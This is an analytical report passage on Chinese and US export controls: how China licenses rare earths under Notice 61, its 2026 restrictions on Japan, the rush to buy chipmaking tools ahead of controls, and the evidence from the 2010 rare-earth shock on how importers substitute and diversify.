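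The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* reports that MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, had support from China's Shenghe Resources when it developed its Mountain Pass mine in 2017. China put MP Materials on its export control list in June 2026. In terms of Clayton and colleagues' model, China uses its power over buyers when it withholds magnets. Withholding know-how preserves that power by keeping buyers' alternatives to Chinese supply poor.

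### A magnet made outside China

Suppose a German factory makes a neodymium magnet worth $10, using Chinese dysprosium metal worth 50 cents. The prices are invented, but the steps follow Notice 61.

If Chinese dysprosium makes up 5 percent of the value of a magnet made in a German factory, fifty times the 0.1 percent threshold, the factory needs a licence from Beijing to sell the magnet to a motor maker in Poland. It doesn't need a licence to sell to another German company, because the magnet stays in Germany, but it must still give the buyer a "declaration of compliance" that states the percentage of Chinese content and explains the rules.

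The Polish company builds the magnet into a motor worth $250. The dysprosium is now 0.2 percent of the motor's value, so the company needs its own licence to ship the motor to France. If the motor were worth $800, the share would be about 0.06 percent and the 0.1 percent rule would not apply. If the $800 motor contained four such magnets, the share would be 0.25 percent and the rule would apply. In general, a listed part falls under the rule if it is worth no more than $1,000 for each dollar's worth of Chinese dysprosium it contains.

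Where the original magnet goes also matters:

| Buyer or use | Treatment under Notice 61 |
|---|---|
| Polish maker of car motors | Ordinary licence review |
| Dutch maker of equipment for 14-nanometre chips | Case-by-case review |
| French missile maker | Refusal in principle |
| Company half-owned by a firm on China's export control list | Refusal in principle |
| Relief agency, for emergency medical equipment | No licence, but the exporter must notify MOFCOM within 10 working days |
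| Motor maker in China | No licence under this notice |

The German factory could escape the 0.1 percent rule by buying its dysprosium outside China. It could keep using Chinese neodymium, which is not on the first list. But if it had learned its magnet-making process from a Chinese company, the technology rule could still apply.

Chinese officials could not inspect all these factories. The notice relies instead on a declaration that each company passes to the next, so a buyer cannot easily plead ignorance. A company that cheats risks losing its Chinese supplies. That threat is strong while the German factory needs Chinese dysprosium but much weaker once it has another source, so the rule would be hardest to enforce against the companies that had done the most to replace Chinese supplies.

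### What a licence can do that a ban cannot

A ban is a single signal to every buyer at once, whereas under a licence requirement each decision by China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) is a separate signal. The target learns something from how long MOFCOM takes to decide as well as from the decision itself.

Besides slowing approvals during a dispute, officials can choose between buyers. They can approve a German carmaker's application and keep its American competitor waiting, which gives the German government a reason not to join an American measure. They can also suspend a licence already granted if they think the risks have changed. A single licence lasts at most a year, so a buyer that depends on one needs China to keep granting new ones, much as ZTE needed the United States to keep renewing its temporary licence.

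MOFCOM also gains useful information from license applications. In Morgan and Miers's threat game, the sender does not know which targets are weak. A buyer reveals much of this when it documents what it needs, for which product and in what quantity. American and European companies cannot easily withhold these details, because an incomplete application gives the ministry a good reason for delay. Over time the ministry can learn which factories would stop first in a cut-off, and which orders have shrunk because a buyer has found another source.

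Licensing costs China less than a ban because approved sales still bring in revenue. Quek's results imply that such a low-cost signal should not convince many people by itself. The shortages of spring 2025 were more persuasive because foreign governments saw what slow licensing could do.

The main drawback is that a company that has waited twelve weeks may not know whether it has offended Beijing or an official is simply overworked, and in either case it has reason to look for another supplier. In October 2025 MOFCOM tried to limit this reaction by saying, in comments carried by the metals news service SMM, that the new controls were narrow and that it would make licensing easier. Outsiders cannot easily verify such a promise, and officials can quietly stop honouring it.

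### What China suspended and what it kept

China suspended much of this system in November 2025, after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea, but it kept the April licensing rules that had stopped production at car factories. A year later it extended the suspensions for only two months. The table shows the status of the rules in early December 2026, based on Pillsbury's summary and the later announcements.

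| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing since 2023 | Gallium and germanium, all destinations | In force |
| Notice 46 of 2024, first clause | All dual-use items for US military users or uses | Ban in force |
| Notice 46 of 2024, second clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Notice 10 of 2025 | Items made from tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | Licensing in force |
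| Notice 18 of 2025 | Seven rare earths and magnets containing them | Licensing in force |
| Notices 55 to 58 of 2025 | Superhard materials, rare-earth equipment, five more rare earths, batteries | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Notices 61 and 62 of 2025 | Foreign-made goods and rare-earth technology | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

The January 10 date comes from a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), but Global Trade Alert now gives January 11 as the starting date for Notice 61. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the later date for the second clause of Notice 46. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on sales to the American military was never part of the deal.

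Most of the suspended rules had not yet taken effect when China paused them. The 0.1 percent rule, for example, was due to start on 1 December 2025. The suspension therefore changed less for an ordinary buyer of dysprosium than the headlines implied. The buyer still needed a licence, and its supply depended on how readily MOFCOM approved one.

### A message through Japan

Two months after China eased its export controls on the United States, it tightened them on Japan, an American ally. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had suggested in November 2025 that Japanese forces might respond to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Beijing demanded that Japan correct its "mistaken words and actions" and threatened unspecified measures if it did not. On 6 January 2026 MOFCOM banned dual-use exports to Japan for military users, military purposes, or anything else that might strengthen Japan's military.

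The ban appeared narrow, but Chavez (2026), in *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*, noted that China had not specified which items it covered and that experts thought rare earths might be among them. On the same day, the state newspaper China Daily reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government was considering tighter licence reviews for rare earths going to Japan. Geopolitechs' *China Plans to Reimpose Rare Earth Export Controls on Japan* reproduces both texts. It also includes a Nomura Research Institute estimate that losing Chinese rare earths for three months would cost Japan about ¥660 billion, and that losing them for a year would cost ¥2.6 trillion, or 0.43 percent of national output.

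The trade data suggest that China carried out the unofficial threat as well as the official one. In July, Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*, a Kyodo report based on Chinese figures, found that China had exported no dysprosium or terbium to Japan since January. It had also stopped exporting unalloyed yttrium and scandium, molybdenum powder and some tungsten products to Japan. Germanium and graphite exports had barely changed.

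Japanese import figures differ slightly. *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (Global Times, 2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that Japan received no Chinese dysprosium in four of the first six months, which implies that some arrived in the other two. Shipping times or different product categories may explain the difference. Japan's total imports of dysprosium materials fell to 13 tons in the half-year, and its yttrium imports fell by 74 percent.

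China continued to export magnets to Japan, but the volume was 52.2 percent lower in July 2026 than a year earlier and 17.1 percent lower in August, when it was about 212 tons. Exports of unwrought tungsten were down 94.7 percent in August, and graphite exports had also fallen sharply by then. These comparisons understate the total effect of Chinese licensing on rare earths and tungsten, because both were already subject to export controls in the summer of 2025.

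Japan has protested and looked for supplies in the United States, Australia and Vietnam, but Nikkei reported in August that these sources did not yet provide a stable supply. In October the Financial Times reported that Japan had asked the United States to help get China to ease the restrictions as a yttrium shortage approached. China's foreign ministry replied that the controls were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and its acquisition of nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). Takaichi does not appear to have withdrawn the remarks.

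China's demands have also grown less clear. A prime minister can retract a statement, but Japan cannot easily prove that it is not remilitarising, so it is unclear what would satisfy the second demand. In June China banned dual-use sales to 20 more Japanese entities, bringing the total under the ban to 40, and put another 20 on its watch list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026).

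The message to other countries is clearer. A country can lose its supply of dysprosium over a leader's comment on Taiwan, and an American truce with China does not protect American allies. Peterson's work on sanction threats suggests that such follow-through makes the next threat more believable. The case may persuade some governments to say less about Taiwan, but it also gives them a strong reason to buy elsewhere, as Japan has been trying to do since China restricted rare earth exports to it in 2010.

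### The regulations of April 2026

In April 2026 the State Council issued two sets of regulations that could make it risky to buy from suppliers outside China. The first, Decree 834, concerns supply chain security. It allows the government to impose trade bans or special import fees on countries that discriminate against China, and to investigate foreign companies that interrupt normal dealings with Chinese partners or discriminate against them.

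The regulation's wording about companies is close to that of the unreliable entity list, but a cabinet regulation carries more legal weight than a ministry's provisions. The regulation also covers threats of substantial harm to Chinese supply chains, as well as actual harm. The American law firm Debevoise says in *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) that it is unclear how far a company can diversify away from China without inviting an investigation. The Chinese firm Zhong Lun thinks that even moving a production line to Southeast Asia might invite one, according to its *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*.

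The same decree encourages Chinese companies to diversify their suppliers and directs officials to build up stockpiles and spare capacity. China is preparing for other countries' controls while warning foreign companies not to prepare too openly for its own. In response, a company may postpone a move, or it may move quietly and avoid public talk of "de-risking", which is close to what Debevoise advises. In June MOFCOM published 22 articles of procedure for the investigations, according to Xinhua's *China issues, implements rules for industrial, supply chain security investigations* (2026).

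Decree 835 targets foreign laws that reach into China's affairs. If the justice ministry finds that a foreign measure is "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction", nobody may carry it out or help to do so. Chinese companies can apply for an exemption, and can sue those who comply with the foreign rule. The government can put foreign offenders on a new "malicious entity list" and impose penalties that include asset freezes and trade bans. The list can also include those who "promote" such measures, which Debevoise thinks might extend to lobbyists. The decree also asserts China's own right to regulate conduct abroad that has an "appropriate" connection with China, so Beijing has not given up the approach it took in Notice 61.

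China took more than two years to add the first name to its unreliable entity list, but it used Decree 835 within weeks. The justice ministry made its first finding on 15 May, against measures in a European Union subsidy investigation, according to the law firm Linklaters. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* reports a second finding on EU subsidy investigations on 19 August. MOFCOM issued a blocking order against American measures on 2 May, but the Chinese law firm Fangda notes that it did so under older rules.

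## What happens between an announcement and its effective date

Until a control takes effect, the target can still lawfully buy whatever the sender plans to restrict, so buying ahead is usually its quickest countermeasure.

### Why notice starts a rush

A buyer that orders early has to finance and store goods it does not need yet, and they may be out of date before it uses them. A buyer that waits may find it cannot buy at all. Let *p* be the chance of being cut off, *L* the loss if that happens and *k* the extra cost of buying early. Buying early makes sense if

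pL > k.

Suppose a chipmaker could buy next year's machine now for an extra $5 million, and would lose $40 million of output without it. It should buy now if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 12.5 percent. A leak, or a bill that will probably fail, can push its estimate above that level, even if the threat is much too weak to win a concession.

If buyers purchase at *m* times their normal rate for *n* months, they end up with (*m* − 1)*n* months of extra supply. At 1.7 times the normal rate, five months' notice lets them build up three and a half months of extra stock, which delays the control's effect on them by the same amount. Suppliers' capacity limits *m*, since a toolmaker cannot double its output in a few months.

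The type of product also matters. Manufacturers use up memory chips by building them into other products, but a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, can run for many years if its owner can get parts and repairs.

### The rush for chipmaking tools in 2023

The United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 with very little warning. Japan and the Netherlands, which also make such tools, took longer to write their own rules. Japan's took effect on 23 July 2023 and the Dutch rules on 1 September, so Chinese chipmakers had between nine and eleven months after the American rule to buy from those two countries.

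China's imports of chipmaking tools reached nearly $5 billion in June and July 2023, up 70 percent from $2.9 billion a year earlier, according to China Economic Review's *China chipmaking equipment imports hit record highs*. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan. Shen (2023) reported that imports of Dutch lithography machines, nearly all made by ASML, rose 64.8 percent to $2.58 billion in the first seven months. That already exceeded ASML's forecast of its China sales for the whole year. Buyers hurried because licences might be delayed or never granted once the rules took effect, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Preparing for Western Sanctions... China Imports Record-High Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment in June-July*.

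If imports would otherwise have stayed at the previous year's level, the rush brought in about $2 billion of extra tools in two months. That estimate is probably too high, because Chinese chipmakers were expanding anyway and nobody knows how much of the increase came from tools the new rules covered. ASML said later that year that most of the machines it was shipping to China filled orders from 2022 or earlier, when it could not keep up with demand.

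### Telling a rush from ordinary growth

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, uses sales data from the world's five largest toolmakers. The table shows China's share of the lithography machines ASML sold, by number of machines.

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |

Immersion machines print finer patterns than dry ones, and the 2023 controls targeted the best immersion machines. Dry machines therefore give a rough idea of ordinary growth. China's share of dry machines rose by 28 percentage points in two years, while its share of immersion machines rose by 44. On that crude comparison, the controls caused the extra 16 points, a little over a third of the immersion increase. The true figure could be higher if buyers were also hoarding dry machines. China's share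 of either type would also rise if customers elsewhere bought less.

The models that Chinese companies chose are better evidence that they were buying ahead of further controls. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's three most advanced immersion machines in late 2023, Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero. Orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Most Chinese factories could still buy it freely, and it can make advanced chips, though less efficiently. Some buyers were substituting it for the restricted models, but they also had good reason to expect that it would be restricted next.

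CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* considers buying ahead of new controls the most likely reason why foreign toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere. The US government has said since 2022 that it will update its controls every year, which has given Chinese buyers advance warning of changes. However, CSIS's own data show that the three largest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China in every year from 2016, and buying ahead cannot explain the years before the modern controls began.

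A rush should also be followed by a dip in sales. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said Chinese purchases would probably fall soon because chipmakers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. The next month, an executive at the American toolmaker Lam Research described "inventory stocking". China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 36 percent in 2024 to about a fifth in late 2026. That looks like the expected dip, although strong demand for AI chips elsewhere would have lowered China's share anyway.

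The rush may have briefly slowed China's own toolmakers. Their research spending has grown more slowly since 2021, and CSIS suggests that stockpiled imports may have temporarily reduced the growth in demand for Chinese tools. An equally plausible explanation, according to CSIS, is that the controls of 2022 and 2023 cut these companies off from foreign parts and expertise.

Companies may also buy ahead of being blacklisted. Figures from the House Select Committee on the CCP imply that Lam's sales to Chinese companies that were not yet on US restricted lists, but would be by February 2025, rose from about $0.4 billion in its 2023 financial year to about $3.3 billion in 2024. The committee thinks some of these companies were standing in for others already on the lists. New factories also buy most of their equipment at the start, so the jump need not mean that anyone foresaw a listing. Even so,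 much of the equipment had arrived before the United States listed several of these buyers in December 2024.

### Memory, AI chips and minerals

RUSI's *Limits of Economic Deterrence in the US-China Tech Competition* reports that Chinese companies also rushed to buy high-end chips before controls began. There are fewer figures for chips than for tools. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, because they expected American limits. The United States imposed those limits in December. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from high-bandwidth memory in the first half of 2024.

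Stockpiling memory only postpones a shortage. One estimate in a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP puts Huawei's output of its best AI chips at 800,000 in 2025, when it could draw on a stockpile, and about 300,000 in 2026 if memory stays scarce. Other estimates for 2025 were only 200,000 to 250,000. The committee links the stockpile to a possible export control violation, but a legally acquired stockpile would also run out.

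The US restriction on Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed to comply with earlier American limits, shows how much a control without notice can stop. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion in the 18 days that remained. Less than three weeks' notice might therefore have let through $2.5 billion of chips. It is unclear how much of the earlier $4.6 billion was buying ahead, because Chinese demand for AI chips was rising anyway. The sudden change also left Nvidia with a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supply contracts it could no longer use.

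In July 2023, China gave about four weeks' notice that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium. According to its customs data, it exported about five tonnes of gallium products and eight tonnes of germanium products that month, and none of either in August, when licensing began. Exporters were still waiting for their first licences, so even buyers who eventually received approval needed some stock in the meantime. Buyers had no such chance to stock up before rare-earth licensing began in April 2025.

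### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office, and most of the requirements were due to take effect on 15 May. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, and most other countries faced limits on the number they could buy. China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out.

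Countries in the middle group had four months to stock up or get the rule changed. The European Commission objected publicly as soon as the rule came out, because it put several EU members, including Poland, in the middle group. Nvidia also campaigned against it. On 13 May, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it, saying the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

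A buyer that had stocked up would have paid early for chips that stayed available. But the Trump administration was dropping its predecessor's rule, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of whether it would carry out its own threats. Other governments could still see from the withdrawal that lobbying during a notice period could work.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press American allies to restrict chipmaking tools as tightly as the United States does. Allies would have 150 days after the bill became law to make enough progress, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Otherwise, the commerce secretary would apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies' tools, though a national security waiver could allow more time for talks.

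According to Senator Ricketts's office (2026), the bill would also cut off foreign equipment, servicing and technical support to every facility run by five Chinese chipmakers: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. The ban on servicing matters because these companies already own many foreign machines.

Ricketts's office announced the bill on 2 April 2026. Even if it had become law on 8 December, the 150 days would have run until May 2027, giving Chinese buyers 13 months' notice. At the buying rate of summer 2023, they could build up about nine months of extra supply in that time.

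The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have already bought enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 that cites the Financial Times. Buying that far ahead suggests they fear losing access, though companies that plan to expand would buy some machines anyway.

*China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reports that 270 of China's ASML scanners can make 7-nanometre chips, which are well behind the best but good enough for AI. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) predicts that China's machines will be able to print millions of high-end chips in 2026. Many of these machines are presumably in use rather than in storage, so a ban on new sales would not stop them.

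The allies have mostly used the time to fight the bill. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. The Dutch parliament argued in a letter to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch have an obvious interest in arguing this, but it is also the main objection to technology controls in general.

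The bill's prospects were still unclear in early December 2026. Congressional leaders wanted to attach several chip measures to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for such measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But on 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the MATCH Act might be left out. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said it was too broad and needed changes first. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to try to block it.

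The MATCH Act makes a clear demand of the Dutch and Japanese governments, with a deadline and a way to avoid the penalty. Morgan and Kobayashi's results suggest that such clarity helps. But China can do nothing to avoid the controls, so although the delay gives allies time to comply, its main effect is to let Chinese companies buy before the controls take effect.

### Notice or surprise

Legal process only partly explains why the US government announces export controls before they take effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most US export control rules from the usual public comment period, so the Commerce Department can often act at once. Congress cannot avoid giving notice, because it debates bills in public.

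Allied coordination is a better reason. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that American toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese companies fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million, while those of ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron more than tripled, to about $4.2 billion. The committee wants tighter allied controls, and some of the restriction lists it counts don't ban tool sales, but the gap is large. American companies also shipped more from factories abroad. CSIS calculates that the three largest companies' China sales were 1.1 times all US exports of such tools to China in 2016, and 3.1 times in 2024.

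A sudden American rule may surprise American companies without cutting off Chinese buyers. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Washington used to tighten its own controls first and give the Netherlands and Japan time to follow, but Congress now thinks that grace period is over. The three governments would block sales to Chinese buyers more effectively if they agreed in private and acted on the same day, provided they could keep the talks secret. As CNAS points out, no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market.

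A sender that gives notice to win a concession can still limit how much the target buys in the meantime. For example, it could cap shipments at the previous year's level until the deadline, or give long notice on things buyers cannot store. A Chinese chipmaker can stockpile machines and spare parts, but not future visits from ASML's engineers.

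## How importers replace what is withheld: rare earths and Korean chip materials

A stockpile runs out, so a target that expects a long cut-off has to find another supplier, make the material itself or redesign its products to need less of it. The fullest evidence on how well these responses work comes from the rare-earth restrictions that China tightened in 2010 and lifted in 2015.

### The shock of 2010

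China encouraged rare-earth exports with tax rebates from 1985, but it introduced export quotas in 1999, ended the rebates in 2005 and added export duties in 2007. By 2009 it mined 98 percent of the world's rare earths. A draft policy that August raised the possibility of banning exports of some heavy rare earths. Yet few governments or companies showed much concern before 2010, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger et al., 2025).

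In July 2010 China cut its rare-earth export quota for the rest of the year by 72 percent, citing illegal mining and pollution. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Two weeks later Japanese companies reported that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped. Japan released the captain within days and some shipments resumed, but traders reported delays until mid-November. China raised some export taxes in January 2011 and extended its quotas to rare-earth alloys in May.

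Rare earth prices peaked in the second half of 2011. Terbium and europium rose to about 10 times their earlier price, and cerium to about 45 times. By comparison, oil rose to about four times its earlier price in the 1974 oil shock.

The United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada challenged the restrictions at the World Trade Organization in March 2012. China argued that it was conserving an exhaustible resource. A panel ruled against China in 2014, finding that the quotas served industrial policy, and China replaced them with export licences in 2015. Importers had to manage for more than four years before they got this relief.

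### Whether there was an embargo

China never announced an embargo on Japan. Premier Wen Jiabao said in October 2010 that China had not obstructed the rare-earth trade and would not. Some later writers accept much of this denial. East Asia Forum's *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (2013) questioned the usual account, and other sceptics point out that Japan's import statistics show no clear break. They attribute the shortage to the July quota cut, which came before the collision.

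Other evidence suggests that China did halt shipments. Japan's trade ministry surveyed 152 companies that autumn. Of the 66 that replied, 31 traded in rare earths, and all 31 reported trouble importing them. Wang, Cook and Teixeira write in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* that traders did not expect exporters to use up their quotas before late October, and that even exporters with quota left had stopped shipping. China's commerce minister suggested on television that companies might be holding back shipments out of patriotism. In 2012 an article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, said China had in fact halted shipments.

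The import statistics are too coarse to show whether shipments stopped. They combine cheap light rare earths with expensive heavy ones, and a monthly total can hide a stoppage of a week or two. Japanese buyers may also have replaced some of the missing supply with material from other countries or from smugglers. An undeclared halt, probably brief and incomplete, fits the evidence best.

The halt may have worked if its aim was to free the captain, though China was also applying other pressure, such as detaining four Japanese nationals. China gained nothing on the islands, and Japan bought several of them from their private owner in 2012. The halt also hurt China. Seaman (2012) reports that manufacturers there soon complained about disrupted supplies of Japanese parts containing rare earths, and thinks this was an important reason for ending the halt.

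### What exposed industries did next

Alfaro and colleagues asked whether the industries that most needed rare earths changed more after 2010 than those that needed little of them. Official statistics do not include how much each industry uses, so the researchers built a measure from a US Geological Survey report on the rare earths in products Americans bought in 2010. They combined this with prices and a table of what American industries buy from one another. The measure includes indirect use, so a carmaker counts as using the neodymium in a motor it buys from a supplier.

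They then weighted each of five elements by how hard it is to replace, on a scale from 0 for an element with perfect substitutes to 100 for one with none. An industry's exposure is

exposure = sum over elements of (amount required × difficulty of replacement).

The second term matters because an industry can use rare earths heavily without being vulnerable. Battery makers needed $6.93 of rare earths for every $1,000 of final sales, all of it lanthanum, while makers of car parts needed only 41 cents' worth. But buyers of nickel-metal hydride batteries, which contain lanthanum, can often switch to lithium-ion ones, whereas car parts contain dysprosium, which is among the hardest elements to replace.

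To measure invention, the researchers collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 language model to assign each patent to an industry and identify those that help manufacturers use rare earths more efficiently or avoid them. For example, General Motors patented a way of coating magnet powder that needs less dysprosium, and Toyota patented an exhaust catalyst without cerium. The Korean company Daesung Electric patented a position sensor that needs no rare-earth magnet, citing "the recent increase of the rare earth price" in its application.

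The comparison covers 2002 to 2018 and controls for each industry's total patenting, for subsidies and for demand in its main export markets. Until 2010, more and less exposed industries followed similar trends. Afterwards, an industry outside China that was one standard deviation more exposed had 7.4 percent more of these rare-earth patents than it would otherwise have had. Chinese industries showed no clear effect.

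Exports followed a similar pattern. For each standard deviation of exposure, annual export growth outside China rose by 0.35 percentage points relative to less exposed industries in the same country. Over the nine years from 2010 to 2018, that adds up to an increase of about 3 percent. Larger quantities account for most of the gain, so exporters were not simply passing on higher costs. The estimate is nearly twice the average for Japan, but only weakly significant for Europe and close to zero for the United States.

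One objection is that electric cars and wind turbines, which both use rare earths, were taking off in the same years. Alfaro and colleagues reply that patenting fell back after China lifted its restrictions in 2015, although demand for green technology kept growing. Exposed industries in China also failed to pull ahead, despite having cheaper rare earths and sharing in the same boom. These replies are good for patents but less conclusive for exports, because Chinese manufacturers differed from foreign ones in many other ways during those years.

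The estimates also compare industries with one another, so they do not show that the restrictions left anyone outside China better off. An exposed industry could have lost sales because of the restrictions and still done better than less exposed industries.

### Why scarcity attracts invention

The industries least able to do without rare earths responded best. Alfaro and colleagues explain this seemingly odd result with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. They compare rare earths with labour.

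Suppose the price of rare earths triples while wages stay the same. Before anyone invents anything, spending on rare earths relative to labour changes by a factor of

3^(1 − ε),

where ε is the elasticity. The study's estimate for transport equipment is 0.77, which gives a factor of about 1.28. Carmakers use less, but not much less, so their rare-earth bill rises by 28 percent relative to wages. For textiles the estimate is 1.39 and the factor is about 0.65, so spending falls by a third. An inventor who can halve the rare earths in a motor therefore has a bigger market after the price rise, while one who could do the same for textiles has a smaller one.

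The researchers put this mechanism into a model of world trade and simulated a Chinese export tax that tripled the price foreigners paid. Technology is fixed in the short-run version, while companies can redirect their research in the long-run version.

| Effect of the simulated tax | Technology fixed | Technology adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Output outside China | −0.041 to −0.076% | −0.013 to −0.029% |
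| Output in China | about +0.15% | +0.056% |
| Consumption in Europe | −0.076% | −0.021% |
| Consumption in Japan | −0.047% | −0.012% |
| Consumption in the United States | −0.039% | −0.009% |
| Consumption in China | +0.120% | +0.030% |

In the short run, foreign manufacturers pay more for their inputs and lose ground to Chinese competitors. In the long run, invention removes roughly two-thirds or more of the foreign losses and a similar share of China's gains. In the transport equipment industry outside China, the balance of invention shifts towards rare earths by about 19 percent. Foreigners still lose a little. The restrictions can backfire in the sense that China gains much less than it might have expected, and some foreign industries grow at the expense of others.

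The model offers less independent support than it seems to, because the researchers set the strength of the research response to match their patent estimate. It also treats the restriction as a high price, so anyone willing to pay can keep buying. In reality, a factory that cannot get a licence may have to stop, as some car plants did in 2025, and the table leaves out such losses. The model also compares only two end states, so it does not show whether reaching the second takes three years or fifteen.

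### The price or the warning

Foreign companies faced a shortage and a warning at the same time, and the Alfaro study cannot fully separate their effects. Its comparison begins in 2010, when China cut the quota, halted shipments to Japan and made it widely known that it was willing to restrict supply. Alfaro and colleagues think downstream companies would have invented less if they had not expected the restrictions to last or return.

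The timing suggests that rising prices were the main cause of the extra research. The draft policy of 2009 had already mentioned export bans, but exposed industries did not start patenting faster until prices rose, and the surge ended when the restrictions did. If the warning had been the main cause, more of the extra research should have continued, because China's willingness to withhold rare earths was as well known in 2016 as in 2011.

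The warning seems to have mattered more for where companies bought their rare earths. Vekasi (2018), in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*, compared Japanese and American imports month by month from 2005 to 2014, using an index of how widely they were spread. The index is 0 when all imports come from one country and approaches 1 as they spread across many. Both countries started at about 0.2. Japan's index reached about 0.6, while the American index rose between 2010 and 2012, then fell back to around 0.4 in 2013 and 2014.

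Vekasi tested whether the September 2010 dispute changed this index after allowing for Chinese quotas and relative prices. The dispute changed Japan's index by about 0.14, which is large on a scale of this kind. The estimated change for the United States was about 0.01 and could easily be due to chance. The quotas had no clear effect once the model included the dispute. This surprised Vekasi, because Japanese officials and companies had said that quotas were driving them to diversify.

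The American comparison is the most persuasive part of the test, because both countries faced the same quotas and the same world market, but China had singled out Japan. The Japanese result alone would be weaker evidence. Vekasi's price variable compares Chinese prices with world prices, so it largely misses a surge that raised both. The dispute variable covers everything after September 2010, including the Japanese subsidies that followed. Even without the dispute, Japan's larger magnet industry gave it more reason to diversify, and some of its efforts had begun before it, such as the rare-earth venture that the trading company Sumitomo formed in Kazakhstan in June 2010.

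Fear also made the shortage worse in 2010, when some companies would not sell their stocks of rare earths because they doubted they could replace them. A warning can therefore raise prices by itself, and the higher prices then encourage the invention that Alfaro and colleagues measured.

### Why new supply came slowly

In October 2010 Japan's trade ministry set aside about ¥42 billion, then worth $513 million, to cut the country's reliance on Chinese rare earths by a third. It accepted 160 projects from 110 companies. Sixty-five aimed to reduce or replace rare earths in products and 62 to recycle them. Another 26 covered experiments and assessments of facilities, and only seven sought new sources of supply. Companies could therefore start most of the projects in their own laboratories and factories.

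Mines took much longer. Japan invested $250 million in the Australian company Lynas in 2011. Malaysia had approved Lynas's processing plant there in 2007, but it did not begin producing light rare earths until 2013. In California, the mining company Molycorp was working to reopen the Mountain Pass mine, which had stopped producing in 2002. It succeeded, but went bankrupt in 2015, the year China lifted its quotas. The mine soon shut down again and resumed production only in 2018, under MP Materials. A new mine takes years to build and then has to survive the low prices that return when China eases its restrictions.

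Japan met its target, at least by weight. China's share of its rare-earth imports fell from more than 90 percent to around 60 percent by early 2018. However, Vekasi notes that much of what Japan bought from Vietnam had come from Chinese mines. Dependence on China has since risen again because demand has outgrown the new supply. *Lessons from Japan’s efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths* cites an estimate by Japan's Institute of Energy Economics that puts it at about 70 percent. CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* credits Japan with real progress in refining, recycling and overseas mining, but calls it misguided to claim that Japan has escaped its dependence.

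A supplier's share of each element matters more than its average share across all of them. Under the substitution formula used earlier, with an elasticity of 2, losing a supplier with a 90 percent share raises an input's cost tenfold, while losing one with a 60 percent share multiplies it by 2.5. By that measure, Japan had removed most of the danger of a general cut-off. But the new sources mainly produced light rare earths, and Japan still depended almost entirely on China for heavy ones such as dysprosium and terbium, which China stopped sending in 2026.

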